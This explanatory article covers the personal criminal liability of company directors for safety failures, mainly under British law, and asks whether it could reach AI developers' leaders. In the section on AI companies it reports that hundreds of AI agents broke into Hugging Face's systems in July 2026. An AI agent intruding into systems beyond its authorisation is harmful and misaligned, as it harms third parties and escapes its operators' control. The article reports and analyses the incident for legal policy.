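# Personal liability of executives for corporate safety failures, and its application to AI developers

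## Why would the law punish an executive when the company broke the rule?

Under some laws, a director or senior manager can be fined, imprisoned or banned from company office because the company they run broke a safety rule. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and South Korea all have such laws, though they differ considerably in what a prosecutor has to prove. In the last few years, legislators and campaigners have begun to argue over whether these laws cover, or should cover, the people who run artificial intelligence companies.

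These laws are exceptions. The ordinary rule is that a company answers for its own breaches and its managers do not.

### The company as a separate person

In law, a company is a person distinct from its owners and officers. It can own a factory, sign a lease, employ staff, sue, and be convicted of a crime. The Law Commission started from this principle in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), its review of the law of England and Wales for the government. It cited official figures of over 5,000 convictions of companies and other organisations in the year to September 2020, about 0.6% of all convictions, but warned that the data contain errors. Many of the convictions were for breaches of environmental or trading rules.

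A company's separate legal identity protects the people behind it. A shareholder can lose the money she invested but not her house. When a court convicts the company, the chief executive gets no criminal record unless a prosecutor has charged her as well and some further rule connects her to the offence.

Safety law also starts with the company. Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts its main duties on the employer, usually a company, which lawyers call the duty holder. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of its employees. This duty covers machinery, working methods, training and supervision. Section 3 covers anyone else the business might endanger, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant.

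A company can be guilty under section 3 even if nobody is hurt. According to guidance for inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, the Court of Appeal held in a 1993 case against the Science Museum that "risk" in that section means the possibility of danger. Corporate manslaughter, however, requires a death.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

Britain and Australia both use "reasonably practicable" for the standard of care, and it is stricter than it sounds. The classic definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate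 to the risk.

HSE uses two extreme cases to teach the test to its new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate if it saves five workers from bruised knees, but not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

The cases in between show how the test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a safety system costs £3 million and would probably prevent deaths and injuries valued at £2 million. An ordinary analysis would reject it, but under the British test the company must install it unless a ratio of 1.5 to 1 counts as gross. HSE has no formula for where "gross" begins, but it considers that the ratio a company must tolerate rises with the size of the risk. A company cannot plead that it is short of money, because inspectors ignore the finances of the individual firm. Nor can it defend a practice by showing that the whole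 industry follows it. The standard does not demand zero risk, and some accidents will happen at companies that have fully complied.

Inspectors rarely do this arithmetic because, for most hazards, they can compare what the company does with recognised good practice. When a technology is too new for such practice to exist, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice directly.

The legal authority for the gross disproportion test is thinner than the regulator's use of it might suggest. The trade magazine SHP has pointed out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it predates the 1974 Act by 25 years. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance. The test is probably the regulator's settled reading of "reasonably practicable", supported by one respectable old judgment.

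### Crimes with and without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes have an external part, which is something the defendant did or failed to do, and a mental part, which lawyers call *mens rea*, or the guilty mind. In fraud by false representation, for example, the external part is the false statement. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knew it was or might be untrue, acted dishonestly, and intended to gain by it or to cause someone a loss. Recklessness is a weaker form of guilty mind, in which the person sees a risk and unreasonably takes it.

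Negligence differs from these because a person can be negligent by falling below a required standard without thinking about it at all. The Law Commission therefore doubts whether negligence is really a state of mind.

Strict liability offences do not require proof of a guilty mind for at least some of the facts. For example, the High Court held the owners of a London newsagent's shop guilty after an assistant sold a lottery ticket to a child under 16, even though the owners were not there.

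The distinction matters for companies because a company has no mind of its own. When an offence requires a guilty mind, a court normally has to find a person whose state of mind counts as the company's, which can be very hard in a large organisation. Safety duties avoid this difficulty. A prosecutor under the 1974 Act does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger, and the court uses the "reasonably practicable" standard to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

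Unlike a company, an executive has a mind, so the drafters of a law that punishes executives must decide whether to require proof of a guilty state of mind. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court has largely limited strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault, to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Where the punishment and stigma are severe, the Court presumes that the prosecution must prove fault.

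### The case for personal exposure, and the worry about unfair blame

The simplest argument is that a court can't send a company to prison. Slabe, a former lawyer who now researches liability for AI, repeats the old complaint that a corporation has "no soul to damn and no body to kick". A court can fine the company, but the fine comes out of the shareholders' investment.

A fine meant to influence a company's managers is paid with other people's money. In 2021 the English utility Southern Water was sentenced after pleading guilty to 51 counts covering 6,971 discharges of untreated sewage into coastal waters between 2010 and 2015. It already had 168 convictions and cautions. The judge wanted a penalty large enough to "bring home to the management" the need to comply, and he chose £90 million. He accepted that the shareholders were not directly responsible and that the fine might harm their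 investments. Fining a public body is an even odder way to influence managers, because it has no shareholders. The same year, a court fined Dudley Group NHS Foundation Trust over £2.5 million after failures of care that led to the deaths of two patients.

Fining a company seems fair to its shareholders, by an argument the Law Commission traces to a 1929 article by C.R.N. Winn. Shareholders do not go to prison or pay the fine themselves. They take the profits in good years and chose the risk of bad management, so they should bear the risk of criminal mismanagement too. The argument does less to show that fines deter, since a pension fund with a 1% holding is in no position to inspect a pumping station.

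A company acts through its managers, whose incentives may differ from its own. If skipping a repair saves £2 million this year and carries a one-in-twenty chance of a £20 million fine some years from now, the expected fine is only £1 million, so the company gains by skipping it. Raising the fine to £60 million brings the expected fine to £3 million, which makes the repair worthwhile for the company. The manager's own incentive hardly changes, particularly if she expects to be in another job by then. Personal exposure, meaning the risk that she herself is fined, jailed, disqualified or barred from a post, is meant to change it. How much it is needed depends on how well boards already discipline careless managers by dismissing them or taking back their bonuses. Evidence is needed to establish whether managers respond to the threat.

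The objection is that such laws convict people who have done little wrong. English law can already punish a director who encourages, assists or procures her company's crime, so the additional provisions matter mostly for directors who did less than that. The Law Commission thinks these provisions raise questions of fairness. Turning a blind eye to someone else's offence is not generally a crime, but under these provisions it can make a director guilty. Many also allow conviction for negligence alone, sometimes for offences that carry prison sentences and serious stigma. The Commission also worried that the provisions might deter people from becoming directors.

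Parliament has not used these clauses with much care either. The Commission found the phrase "consent or connivance" in 1,456 pieces of legislation, and in all thirty that it sampled, the phrase concerned directors' liability for a company's crime. The pattern is hard to explain. For example, the ban on hunting with dogs has such a clause, but the ban on fur farming does not.

The Commission's own answer, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, was that directors should be criminally liable for neglect only where the underlying offence is itself one of strict liability or negligence. That removes the worst mismatch, in which a director can be convicted for carelessness even though the company's offence requires intent. It does not address the worry that the public wants someone to blame after a disaster, and that the most senior person may have known very little about what went wrong.

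### Five routes to an individual

Legislators and courts have found several ways to hold an individual liable for a company's failure. The table shows what a prosecutor or regulator must prove under each, and what they usually don't need to prove.

| Route | What they must show | What they need not show |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative liability | The company committed an offence, and the officer agreed to it, knowingly let it happen or (under some statutes) neglected a duty to prevent it | That the officer carried out the act |
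| Officer due diligence duty | The officer failed to take reasonable steps so that the company met its safety duties | That anyone was hurt |
| Liability by position | The officer's post carried the authority to prevent the violation | That the officer knew about it |
| Senior-officer certification | The officer signed a statement that the company complied with a law, and the statement was false | Which manager caused the breach |
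| Named-role regime | Something went wrong in an area that the firm had assigned to this officer, who in most versions must also have failed to act reasonably | Who was in charge, since the firm has already put that on record |

Section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is the standard British example of derivative liability. Liability by position is an American doctrine. According to Slabe, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), but left a defence for officers who could show they were powerless to prevent it.

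The worry about unfair blame is stronger for some cases in the table than for others. Unfairness is hardly a concern when a director consented to the offence, but it is a serious one when a director's only link to the offence is a job title. An officer who signs a certificate at least knows in advance what she is answering for, though in a large firm she relies on what others tell her.

### Why the leaders of AI companies

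Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders come up in discussions of executive liability partly because they have warned of the danger themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) notes that the heads of all three companies signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction. Executives in other industries often say after an accident that nobody told them of the hazard. A signatory would find that harder to say, but the claim could still be true, because knowing that a technology is dangerous in general is different from knowing about a particular failure.

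The other, more recent reason is that a company may be hard to convict when its AI systems act without human direction. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Slabe argues that no criminal offence squarely fits what happened. An AI system is not a legal person, and the usual rules for convicting a company, in England and in the United States, depend on a human being with a guilty mind. The remaining human choices are which systems to run and with what safeguards, and senior people at the company make or approve them.

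That reasoning does not lead everyone to hold executives liable. Slabe instead proposes an offence for the company. It would be guilty if its AI system caused serious harm and it could not prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal dismissed the industry's "morally binding" safety pledge to the White House as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

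Hawley's co-sponsor on a bill announced the next day, the Democrat Chris Murphy, did target individuals. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes him as saying that it would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable, including developers who fail to build reasonable safeguards against hacking when they had reason to know that an agent was capable of it. But a developer is ordinarily a company, so a chief executive would go to prison under such a law only if one of the routes in the table, or her own direct part in the crime, connected her to the offence.

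## What must be proved against a director under section 37?

British prosecutions of directors over safety failures mostly rely on derivative liability under section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Prosecutors must prove that the company committed an offence, that the defendant was senior enough for section 37 to apply, and that the offence involved the defendant's "consent or connivance" or "neglect". A director convicted under section 37 is guilty of the same offence as the company.

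Later regulations have extended the section, sometimes with changes, to rules on explosives, offshore oil installations, the containment of genetically modified organisms and the prevention of major industrial accidents.

### The company's offence

The prosecutor must prove that the company committed an offence, but the company need not be convicted. According to HSE's *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, a guide for its enforcement staff, HSE can charge the director alone if it has evidence of both the company's offence and the director's part in it. This matters most when the company has no money left. HSE's *Prosecuting individuals* cites a 2013 case at Preston Crown Court in which prosecutors at first charged only the company. The court accepted that the company's liquidation was a change of circumstances that could justify a later case against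 a director.

The company's offence is often the easiest part to prove. In 2003 a worker, Shaun Riley, was driving a dumper truck on a construction site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause, according to the law firm CMS's case note, *R v Chargot*. A jury still convicted his employer and the site's principal contractor, along with a director of both companies.

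The defendants appealed to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, arguing that prosecutors should have had to identify particular things they had done wrong. They lost in December 2008. According to LCCSA's summary of the ruling, *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), prosecutors only have to prove that the company did not achieve the result the Act requires, which in this case was the safety of the people on the site. They must give the defendant fair notice of the case, and a bare assertion that something was unsafe is not enough, but they need not prove specific breaches. The company then has to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

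So a director can be charged over an accident that no one can explain. The prosecutor must still prove her own part in the company's failure, and most of the legal argument has been about this requirement.

### Who is senior enough

Section 37 covers any "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer", and anyone who purports to act as one. "Secretary" means the company secretary, the officer who handles a company's legal formalities. Where a company's members run it themselves, the section treats them as directors.

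"Manager" is the difficult word, because the courts read it much more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which includes someone who runs a shop. In *R v Boal* (1992) the defendant had been in charge of a bookshop for a week when inspectors found fire safety offences. He pleaded guilty under a clause in the fire safety law equivalent to section 37, but the Court of Appeal set the convictions aside. Mr Justice Simon Brown said that such clauses are for people with the power and responsibility to decide company policy and strategy, and are "not meant to strike at underlings". Courts very rarely hear an appeal after a guilty plea, and the summary *Regina v Boal (Francis)* explains that they do so only where the defendant has probably lost a defence that would have succeeded.

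In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1972), a consumer protection provision worded almost identically to section 37 did not cover the store manager. The case is better known for its rule about whose state of mind counts as the company's.

A person can also qualify without a seat on any board. *Armour v Skeen* (1977) concerned the Director of Roads at Strathclyde Regional Council in Scotland. The council had required him to write a safety policy for his department, and he had not done so. The court decided that he came within the words "manager, secretary or other similar officer" in section 37, although his title did not make him a "director" under that section. HSE takes from these cases that liability depends on a person's actual authority in the organisation, not their job title. It tells its staff to collect evidence of the person's place in the management structure, for example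 from the company's written safety policy.

### Consent, connivance and neglect

The Court of Appeal held in *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1995)* that a director consents to an offence if she knows the facts that make it up and agrees to run the business on that basis. She does not need to know that those facts amount to a crime, since ignorance of the law is no defence.

Connivance also requires knowledge, but a director can connive without agreeing to anything if she knows what is going on and lets it continue. One of HSE's two guides defines connivance simply as being aware of what was going on. In the other, it implies "both knowledge and a decision made on such knowledge". The second definition is fairer, because a director who spends a week trying to fix a hazard is aware of it throughout but should not be treated as conniving at it. For further discussion, HSE refers its staff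 to several older cases, including *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970).

Neglect means failing to do something that the director's position required. In *Regina v P* (2007), the Court of Appeal considered the harder question of how much the director must have known. A six-year-old boy was riding as a passenger on a forklift truck at some docks when it hit another truck, which was carrying a newspaper reel loose on top of two clamped ones. The collision threw him off. Prosecutors said that carrying reels this way was common at the docks and obviously dangerous. They charged the managing director, who also chaired the company's safety committee. Before the trial, the judge ruled that to prove neglect they would have to show that he knew the material facts. The prosecutors appealed.

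The judge appears to have taken the ruling from an earlier prosecution over the Hatfield rail crash. Mr Justice MacKay held there that an officer "ought to have been aware" of a danger only if he suspected it and avoided finding out more because he feared the answer. Neither laziness nor gross negligence would be enough.

The Court of Appeal thought that this set the burden too high. Turning a blind eye is the test for connivance, and Parliament had plainly meant neglect to be something different. Parliament had also not written "wilful neglect". The judges preferred the approach of a Scottish appeal, *Wotherspoon v HM Advocate* (1978). Under that approach, a court asks whether the functions of the defendant's post included a step that would have helped to prevent the offence, and whether she could and should have taken it, given what she knew or ought to have known. If she did not know of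 the danger, the question is whether the circumstances should have "put her on enquiry", meaning given her reason to check whether proper safety procedures were in place. The trial judge had also required proof that the neglect caused or contributed to the company's breach, and the Court of Appeal did not change that part of his ruling.

The Court of Appeal has the better reading of the statute, because if neglect required a blind eye, the word would add nothing to connivance. MacKay's reading, though, better addresses the Law Commission's later concern about convicting directors for negligence alone. Soon after the judgment, the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 increased the risk to directors by making prison a possible sentence for most safety offences. But a director is not guilty under the test merely because something went wrong while she was in charge. The judges accepted that,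 on the facts at the docks, prosecutors might have no case unless they showed that the managing director knew about the loose reels.

The House of Lords used the same approach a year later in *Chargot*. According to a summary on the legal database Casemine, *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, the director's own statement showed that he was directly involved in controlling the work, so the jury could infer at least neglect. Neglect is therefore much easier to prove against a director who runs the site himself than against one who only reads quarterly reports about it.

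### A plant director who ignores a warning

Suppose a company has one chemical plant, and its operations director, Anna, sits on the board and controls the maintenance budget. In March an engineer emails her to say that a relief valve on a reactor has failed its test. The valve is meant to release pressure before the reactor bursts. Replacing it would cost £15,000 and stop production for two days. Anna does nothing, and in June an HSE inspector finds the reactor still running with the faulty valve. Nobody has been hurt.

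The company has very probably committed an offence. It exposed its workers to the risk of an explosion, and it could hardly claim that £15,000 and two days' output were grossly disproportionate to that risk. Anna is clearly senior enough for section 37 to apply to her, though a shift supervisor who had received the same email probably would not be.

To prove consent, the prosecutor would need evidence that Anna read the email and agreed to carry on regardless. She might, for example, have approved a production schedule in April that kept the reactor running. Saying she had never heard of the regulation on relief valves would not help her.

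If she read the email, never answered it and said nothing while the reactor kept running, the prosecutor would allege connivance. The result should be the same if she saw the subject line, guessed the rest and chose not to open the message, because the Court of Appeal treats turning a blind eye as connivance.

Neglect matters if Anna can show that she never saw the email. The prosecutor would then look at what her job required. Suppose she was supposed to review the valve tests every month, and the March report had a blank where this valve's result should have been. She should have asked why, and a jury could convict her for not asking. Her position would be much stronger if she had put a competent plant manager in charge of testing and his reports had wrongly stated that every valve had passed. Nothing would then have put her on enquiry, unless she had some reason to distrust the reports.

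The prosecutor could allege all three versions against Anna from the start, as in *Regina v P*, where the charge alleged "consent and/or connivance and/or" neglect. Not having read an email would protect her only against the first two.

### Whom HSE chooses to prosecute

Prosecutors need enough evidence of guilt, and they must also decide that a prosecution would be in the public interest. HSE does not expect to prosecute every director whose consent, connivance or neglect it could prove. It tells its staff to ask whether the matter was really under the director's control, whether she knew about it and whether she failed to take obvious steps. They also consider whether she had been warned, and whether she knowingly compromised safety for her own gain or the company's. A warning to the company counts against a director if she knew of it or reasonably ought to have known. Individuals rarely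 receive written advice, so a director gets no credit for having received none, but ignoring it is a strong aggravating factor.

HSE warns in its enforcement guide that poorly judged prosecutions could make directors and senior managers refuse to accept explicit responsibility for safety.

Until 2022 the inspectors who investigated a case also decided whether to prosecute. HSE's lawyers now make that decision. *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025), a review by the national prosecution inspectorate, HMCPSI, found the lawyers' decisions generally sound. Most of the available figures on directors date from before this change.

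### Section 7 and manslaughter

Section 7 of the same Act requires every employee, however senior, to take reasonable care for their own and others' safety and to co-operate with their employer's safety arrangements. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the company committed an offence. HSE mostly uses section 7 against people who have shown reckless disregard for safety, and generally does not use it against a worker whose mistake arose from the employer's own bad procedures. Weightmans, a law firm, describes a site supervisor who was supposed to isolate a waste-sorting line before a repair but became distracted. The line restarted and caught a worker's arm. The supervisor pleaded guilty under section 7 and received a four-month suspended sentence. When a director is also an employee, HSE chooses between sections 7 and 37 by asking whether she was directing the company's affairs at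 the time or carrying out its procedures like any other employee.

Gross negligence manslaughter is a much more serious crime, and prosecutors can charge a person of any rank with it. The defendant's own breach of a duty of care must have caused a death and been bad enough for a jury to regard it as criminal. The prosecutor does not need to prove an offence by the company. Parliament created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter for organisations.

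### Penalties

The law firm Pinsent Masons says a person convicted under section 37 faces an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison. According to Hill Dickinson's *HSE fines and enforcement update*, directors who might once have received nominal fines now risk prison. The prison sentence for manslaughter can be longer.

The court can also disqualify her under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, for up to five years in a magistrates' court and up to fifteen in the Crown Court. While disqualified, she needs the court's permission to be a director or to take any part, directly or indirectly, in managing a company. The offence must be connected with the management of a company and be one that the Crown Court can try, even if magistrates heard the case. HSE instructs its staff to remind the court of this power in every such case.

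The heaviest sentences seem to go to people who acted dishonestly. Weightmans reports that an asbestos firm deliberately cut corners and falsified documents. The court fined the company £100,000, jailed its director for ten months and disqualified him for five years. Its contracts manager got fifteen months in jail and a ten-year ban. A person can be sentenced even if nobody was injured. A man who ran a roofing business received a suspended sentence of thirteen months after a member of the public complained that his workers had no scaffolding or edge protection.

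### How many directors HSE prosecutes

Figures for section 37 prosecutions come mainly from freedom of information requests, and they are inconsistent. Cedrec's *More prosecutions for senior managers* (2012) reported that HSE had prosecuted 43 directors, senior managers and company secretaries under section 37 in 2010/11, the highest figure in twelve years. The same article gives 35 for that year, although its breakdown adds up to 43. Kingsley Napley's *Increased prosecutions of individuals and more prison sentences in health and safety* (2016) gives 31, citing figures the *Financial Times* obtained from HSE. The sources may be counting different things, such as cases and people. Personnel Today's *Six per cent rise in health and safety prosecutions* gives a total for 2003/04.

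The latest count of section 37 cases, for 2018/19, is in *Most recent HSE statistics show limited action against management*, by Eversheds Sutherland lawyers Verrico and Steele.

| Year | Directors and managers prosecuted | Convicted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003/04 | 17 | 11 | Personnel Today |
| 2005/06 | 10 | not given | Cedrec |
| 2008/09 | 36 | not given | Cedrec |
| 2009/10 | 36 | not given | Cedrec |
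| 2010/11 | 43 (or 31) | not given | Cedrec (Kingsley Napley) |
| 2011/12 | 23 | not given | Kingsley Napley |
| 2014/15 | 15 | not given | Kingsley Napley |
| 2015/16 | 46 | 34 | Kingsley Napley |
| 2018/19 | 29 | 23 | Verrico and Steele |

The number of directors prosecuted varies too much from year to year to show a trend. It tripled in 2015/16, while the number of ordinary employees HSE prosecuted fell from ten to one, and a lawyer quoted by SHP saw an "increased zeal" to pursue the most senior people. Three years later, the number of directors prosecuted had fallen by more than a third.

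HSE has also been bringing fewer prosecutions overall. It completed 361 in 2018/19 and 216 in 2022/23, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*. That is a fall of 40%, although the article gives it as 67%. There were 246 in 2024/25. If the section 37 count is comparable with these totals, section 37 cases were about 8% of prosecutions in 2018/19. At the same share, there would have been about twenty in 2024/25, but this is only a guess.

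In 2010/11, 21 of the 43 prosecutions followed investigations where no incident had occurred, and only seven followed a death. This is some evidence that HSE uses section 37 to deal with danger as well as to assign blame after a tragedy.

Individuals escape conviction more often than companies do. In 2015/16, 74% of prosecuted directors and managers were convicted, against about 95% in safety cases generally. Kingsley Napley suggests that individuals are more likely to fight the charge, while most companies plead guilty, and that juries are less willing to convict a person than a company. But according to Birketts' *Prosecutions of directors more than doubled*, only one of the twelve people who escaped conviction that year was found not guilty, and HSE offered no evidence against the other eleven, so juries' reluctance can't explain much of the gap. HSE may have dropped some of those cases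 because the company had pleaded guilty, but the figures don't include HSE's reasons.

Courts convicted 34 people in 2015/16 and gave 12 of them prison sentences, the longest of which was two years. In 2018/19 they convicted 23 and gave nine of them prison sentences, ranging from a suspended term to ten months. They disqualified only four of the 23 from being directors, for between three and seven years, even though HSE's policy is to remind courts that they have this power.

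### Small firms and large ones

These totals don't separate small firms from large ones, but the other evidence suggests that directors of large companies are almost never convicted. Verrico and Steele could not trace any director or manager of a large company among the people convicted in 2018/19. They defend companies for a living, so they have good reason to notice such a case, but their finding covers only one year and 23 convictions.

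Large organisations do appear regularly as defendants. *2025's five most important UK health and safety prosecutions* (Clancy and Curran, 2026) describes cases against Cambridgeshire County Council, British Airways, Tata Steel, Shell and a manufacturing firm in Newbury, but mentions no charge against any individual. Some of the facts seem to raise the question of whether an individual should have been charged. Shell left temporary pipework on a North Sea platform for seven years without adequate inspection or maintenance, and it corroded and failed, putting more than 170 workers at risk. British Airways had discussed the danger of falls with HSE before two of its baggage handlers were badly hurt. Somebody in each organisation presumably knew of the danger, or should have, but not necessarily anyone senior enough for section 37 to apply.

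The largest fines of 2023 also went to organisations such as Transport for London, which paid £10 million over the Croydon tram disaster, and Network Rail. BPCA (2024), a trade association for pest controllers, lists these fines alongside a Birmingham case in which a wall collapsed and the court jailed two directors.

HSE's instructions help to produce this pattern. HSE acknowledges that it is easier to find evidence against lower-level managers, who are closer to the daily work, but tells its staff to pursue senior managers when the main failings were theirs. Where the failings were at corporate level and several managers shared control of the risk, but no individual had been given that control, it advises that action is probably best directed at the company.

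## Why is it hard to pin fault on a large company and its leaders?

Section 37 lets a prosecutor start from the company's breach of a safety duty, which is usually easy to prove. Fraud, bribery and many other serious crimes are harder to prove because they require a guilty mind, and for decades English courts treated only a few people at the very top as the mind of the company. This rule, called the identification doctrine, is easy to satisfy in a firm whose owner does everything herself. *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says it was almost impossible to satisfy in a large, complex organisation.

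### The directing mind

The doctrine began in a civil case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), in which a company that owned an unseaworthy ship wanted to rely on a rule excluding its liability to the owners of the cargo. The House of Lords looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will". Lord Sumption, a later judge, read the case as one where the company had handed its entire business to one agent, who in practice stood in the place of the board. So the phrase originally described a company that one man ran.

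*Tesco v Nattrass* applied the idea to a supermarket chain. A Tesco shop advertised a special offer on washing powder when it had only full-price packs for sale. The store manager had failed to check the display. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. According to the Law Commission, the magistrates convicted Tesco because they did not accept that its own manager was "another person". The Divisional Court thought he was, but upheld the conviction because Tesco had delegated its precautions to him and he had failed to take them. The House of Lords acquitted the company.

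The five judges agreed that a store manager was not the company's directing mind but disagreed about who was. Lord Reid pointed to the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, along with anyone the board had given full discretion to act independently. Lord Diplock looked for the people the company's constitution entrusted with its powers. Viscount Dilhorne wanted someone in actual control who did not answer to another person in the company for how he did his job, a description that few people in a large company fit.

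Some judges saw that this favoured big companies. In *Tesco v Brent* (1993), a shop had sold an age-restricted video to someone too young to buy it. The High Court judged the company by the knowledge of the employee who made the sale, because otherwise a large company would escape conviction where a shopkeeper working alone would not, which Parliament could not have intended. Two years later, Lord Hoffmann generalised this reasoning in *Meridian*, a New Zealand securities case. He said courts should work out how each law's makers meant it to apply to companies, and decide from that whose knowledge should count.

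Criminal courts seldom used the *Meridian* method. The Law Commission had once encouraged them to, but by 2022 it accepted that they rarely did and that prosecutors needed a general rule. The method works well for a narrow offence such as selling videos to children. But fraud can happen in so many ways that judges might need a long series of appeals to settle whose state of mind counts as the company's, and there are thousands of other offences.

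The Barclays ruling of 2018 narrowed the doctrine further. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud, accused the bank of conspiring to commit fraud while it raised about £10 billion during the 2008 financial crisis. The alleged conspirators included the chief executive and the chief finance officer, who both sat on the board. The judges had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, but they still rejected the case against the bank. The executives could negotiate with investors, but a committee of the board made the final decision and did not simply approve whatever they proposed. To count as the bank's mind, the executives would have needed "entire autonomy to do the deal in question". The High Court also approved the trial judge's finding that, on the prosecution's case, the executives had been deceiving the rest of the board, which they would not have needed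 to do if they were the company's directing mind.

The SFO then prosecuted four of the individuals, and all four were acquitted. The bank would therefore probably have avoided conviction under a looser rule too. But the court's reasoning meant that a chief executive could commit fraud in the course of her job without making the company guilty, provided the board had kept final authority.

A published response to the Law Commission's discussion paper defends the doctrine. It argues that criminal liability is a moral judgement, so it makes sense for a company's guilt to depend on the acts and intentions of the person controlling it. Parliament can write a different rule for any offence that needs one. This is a good argument for a company with a controlling person, but in Barclays the judges could not find that even the chief executive was one.

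### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin.

The official inquiry also blamed the company. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reported that the company knew of five earlier sailings with the main bow doors open and had not reacted. Crew members had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Management rejected one request with the note, "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" The inquiry found that the directors did not properly understand their duties. It described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness", a phrase quoted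 in The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?*

Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven people, ranging from the assistant bosun to directors, with manslaughter. The judge, Mr Justice Turner, rejected P&O's argument that only a human being could commit the crime. Douglas, in *Master or Servant*, takes the case to mean that a company could be convicted of manslaughter.

The manslaughter trial over the 1987 British ferry disaster collapsed after 27 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the charges alleged an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. The judge told the jury there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," he said. Prosecutors dropped the charges against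 the other two individuals. The captain's lawyer said his client had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

The case failed partly because of this doctrine and partly because the judge found the evidence too weak against five of the individuals, including the captain. But it shows two ways in which size protects a company. A guilty person may be too junior to count, and knowledge may be spread among many people. Somebody at P&O knew about the five earlier sailings, somebody had read the request for lights, and the assistant bosun knew that he had gone to his cabin. A woman who owned and captained a single ferry would have known all of this, and a jury could have asked whether she had ignored an obvious danger. To convict P&O, prosecutors needed one person at the top who was guilty based on what he himself knew or should have seen.

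In 2022 the Law Commission described the same difficulty in general terms, as the trouble of pinpointing responsibility where decision-making is dispersed. Most reforms since the ferry trial address how senior the person at fault must be, and only a few address knowledge spread across many people.

### Corporate manslaughter without a guilty director

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies only where someone has died. Prosecutors must prove that the way an organisation managed or organised its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The conduct of its "senior management" must be a substantial element in the breach. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them.

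P&O would probably have faced a serious risk of conviction under this test. A jury could have considered the rejected lights, the ignored incidents and the directors' confusion together, without having to find that any one director had seen the danger. The company's best argument would have been that the important decisions were made well below senior management. A large company can make that argument more easily than a small one, so size still offers some protection.

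The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 gives prosecutors no new way to charge directors. Under section 18, an individual cannot be guilty of aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring corporate manslaughter. A director whose own failings led to the death can still be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, or with a safety offence under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, but prosecutors must prove that charge separately.

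The Law Commission suggested in 2022 extending part of this approach, so that courts could find a company negligent even if no individual in it was. This is easier to accept for negligence than for fraud, because a company can fall below a standard when its departments don't share information, but it is odd to say that a company lied when nobody who worked there did.

### Counting senior managers as the company

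Parliament took a simpler approach to crimes that require a guilty mind by widening the group of people whose crimes count as the company's. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 did this for fraud, bribery, money laundering and other economic crimes from December 2023. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which covers every offence, replaced that provision on 29 June 2026.

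Under section 250, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority, the organisation commits it too. The definition of a senior manager closely follows the one in the 2007 Act. Osborne Clarke thinks it could cover regional managers, heads of business divisions and senior project managers. The company need not have authorised the crime. The act only has to be of a type that someone in her position would ordinarily carry out. A finance chief who lies about the company's finances meets this test, because making statements about them is ordinarily part of her job.

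According to Mondaq, the section keeps the old doctrine as an alternative route. The section also covers companies incorporated abroad, which matters for AI developers based in the United States. An organisation is not liable if all of the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and it would not have been guilty had the conduct been its own.

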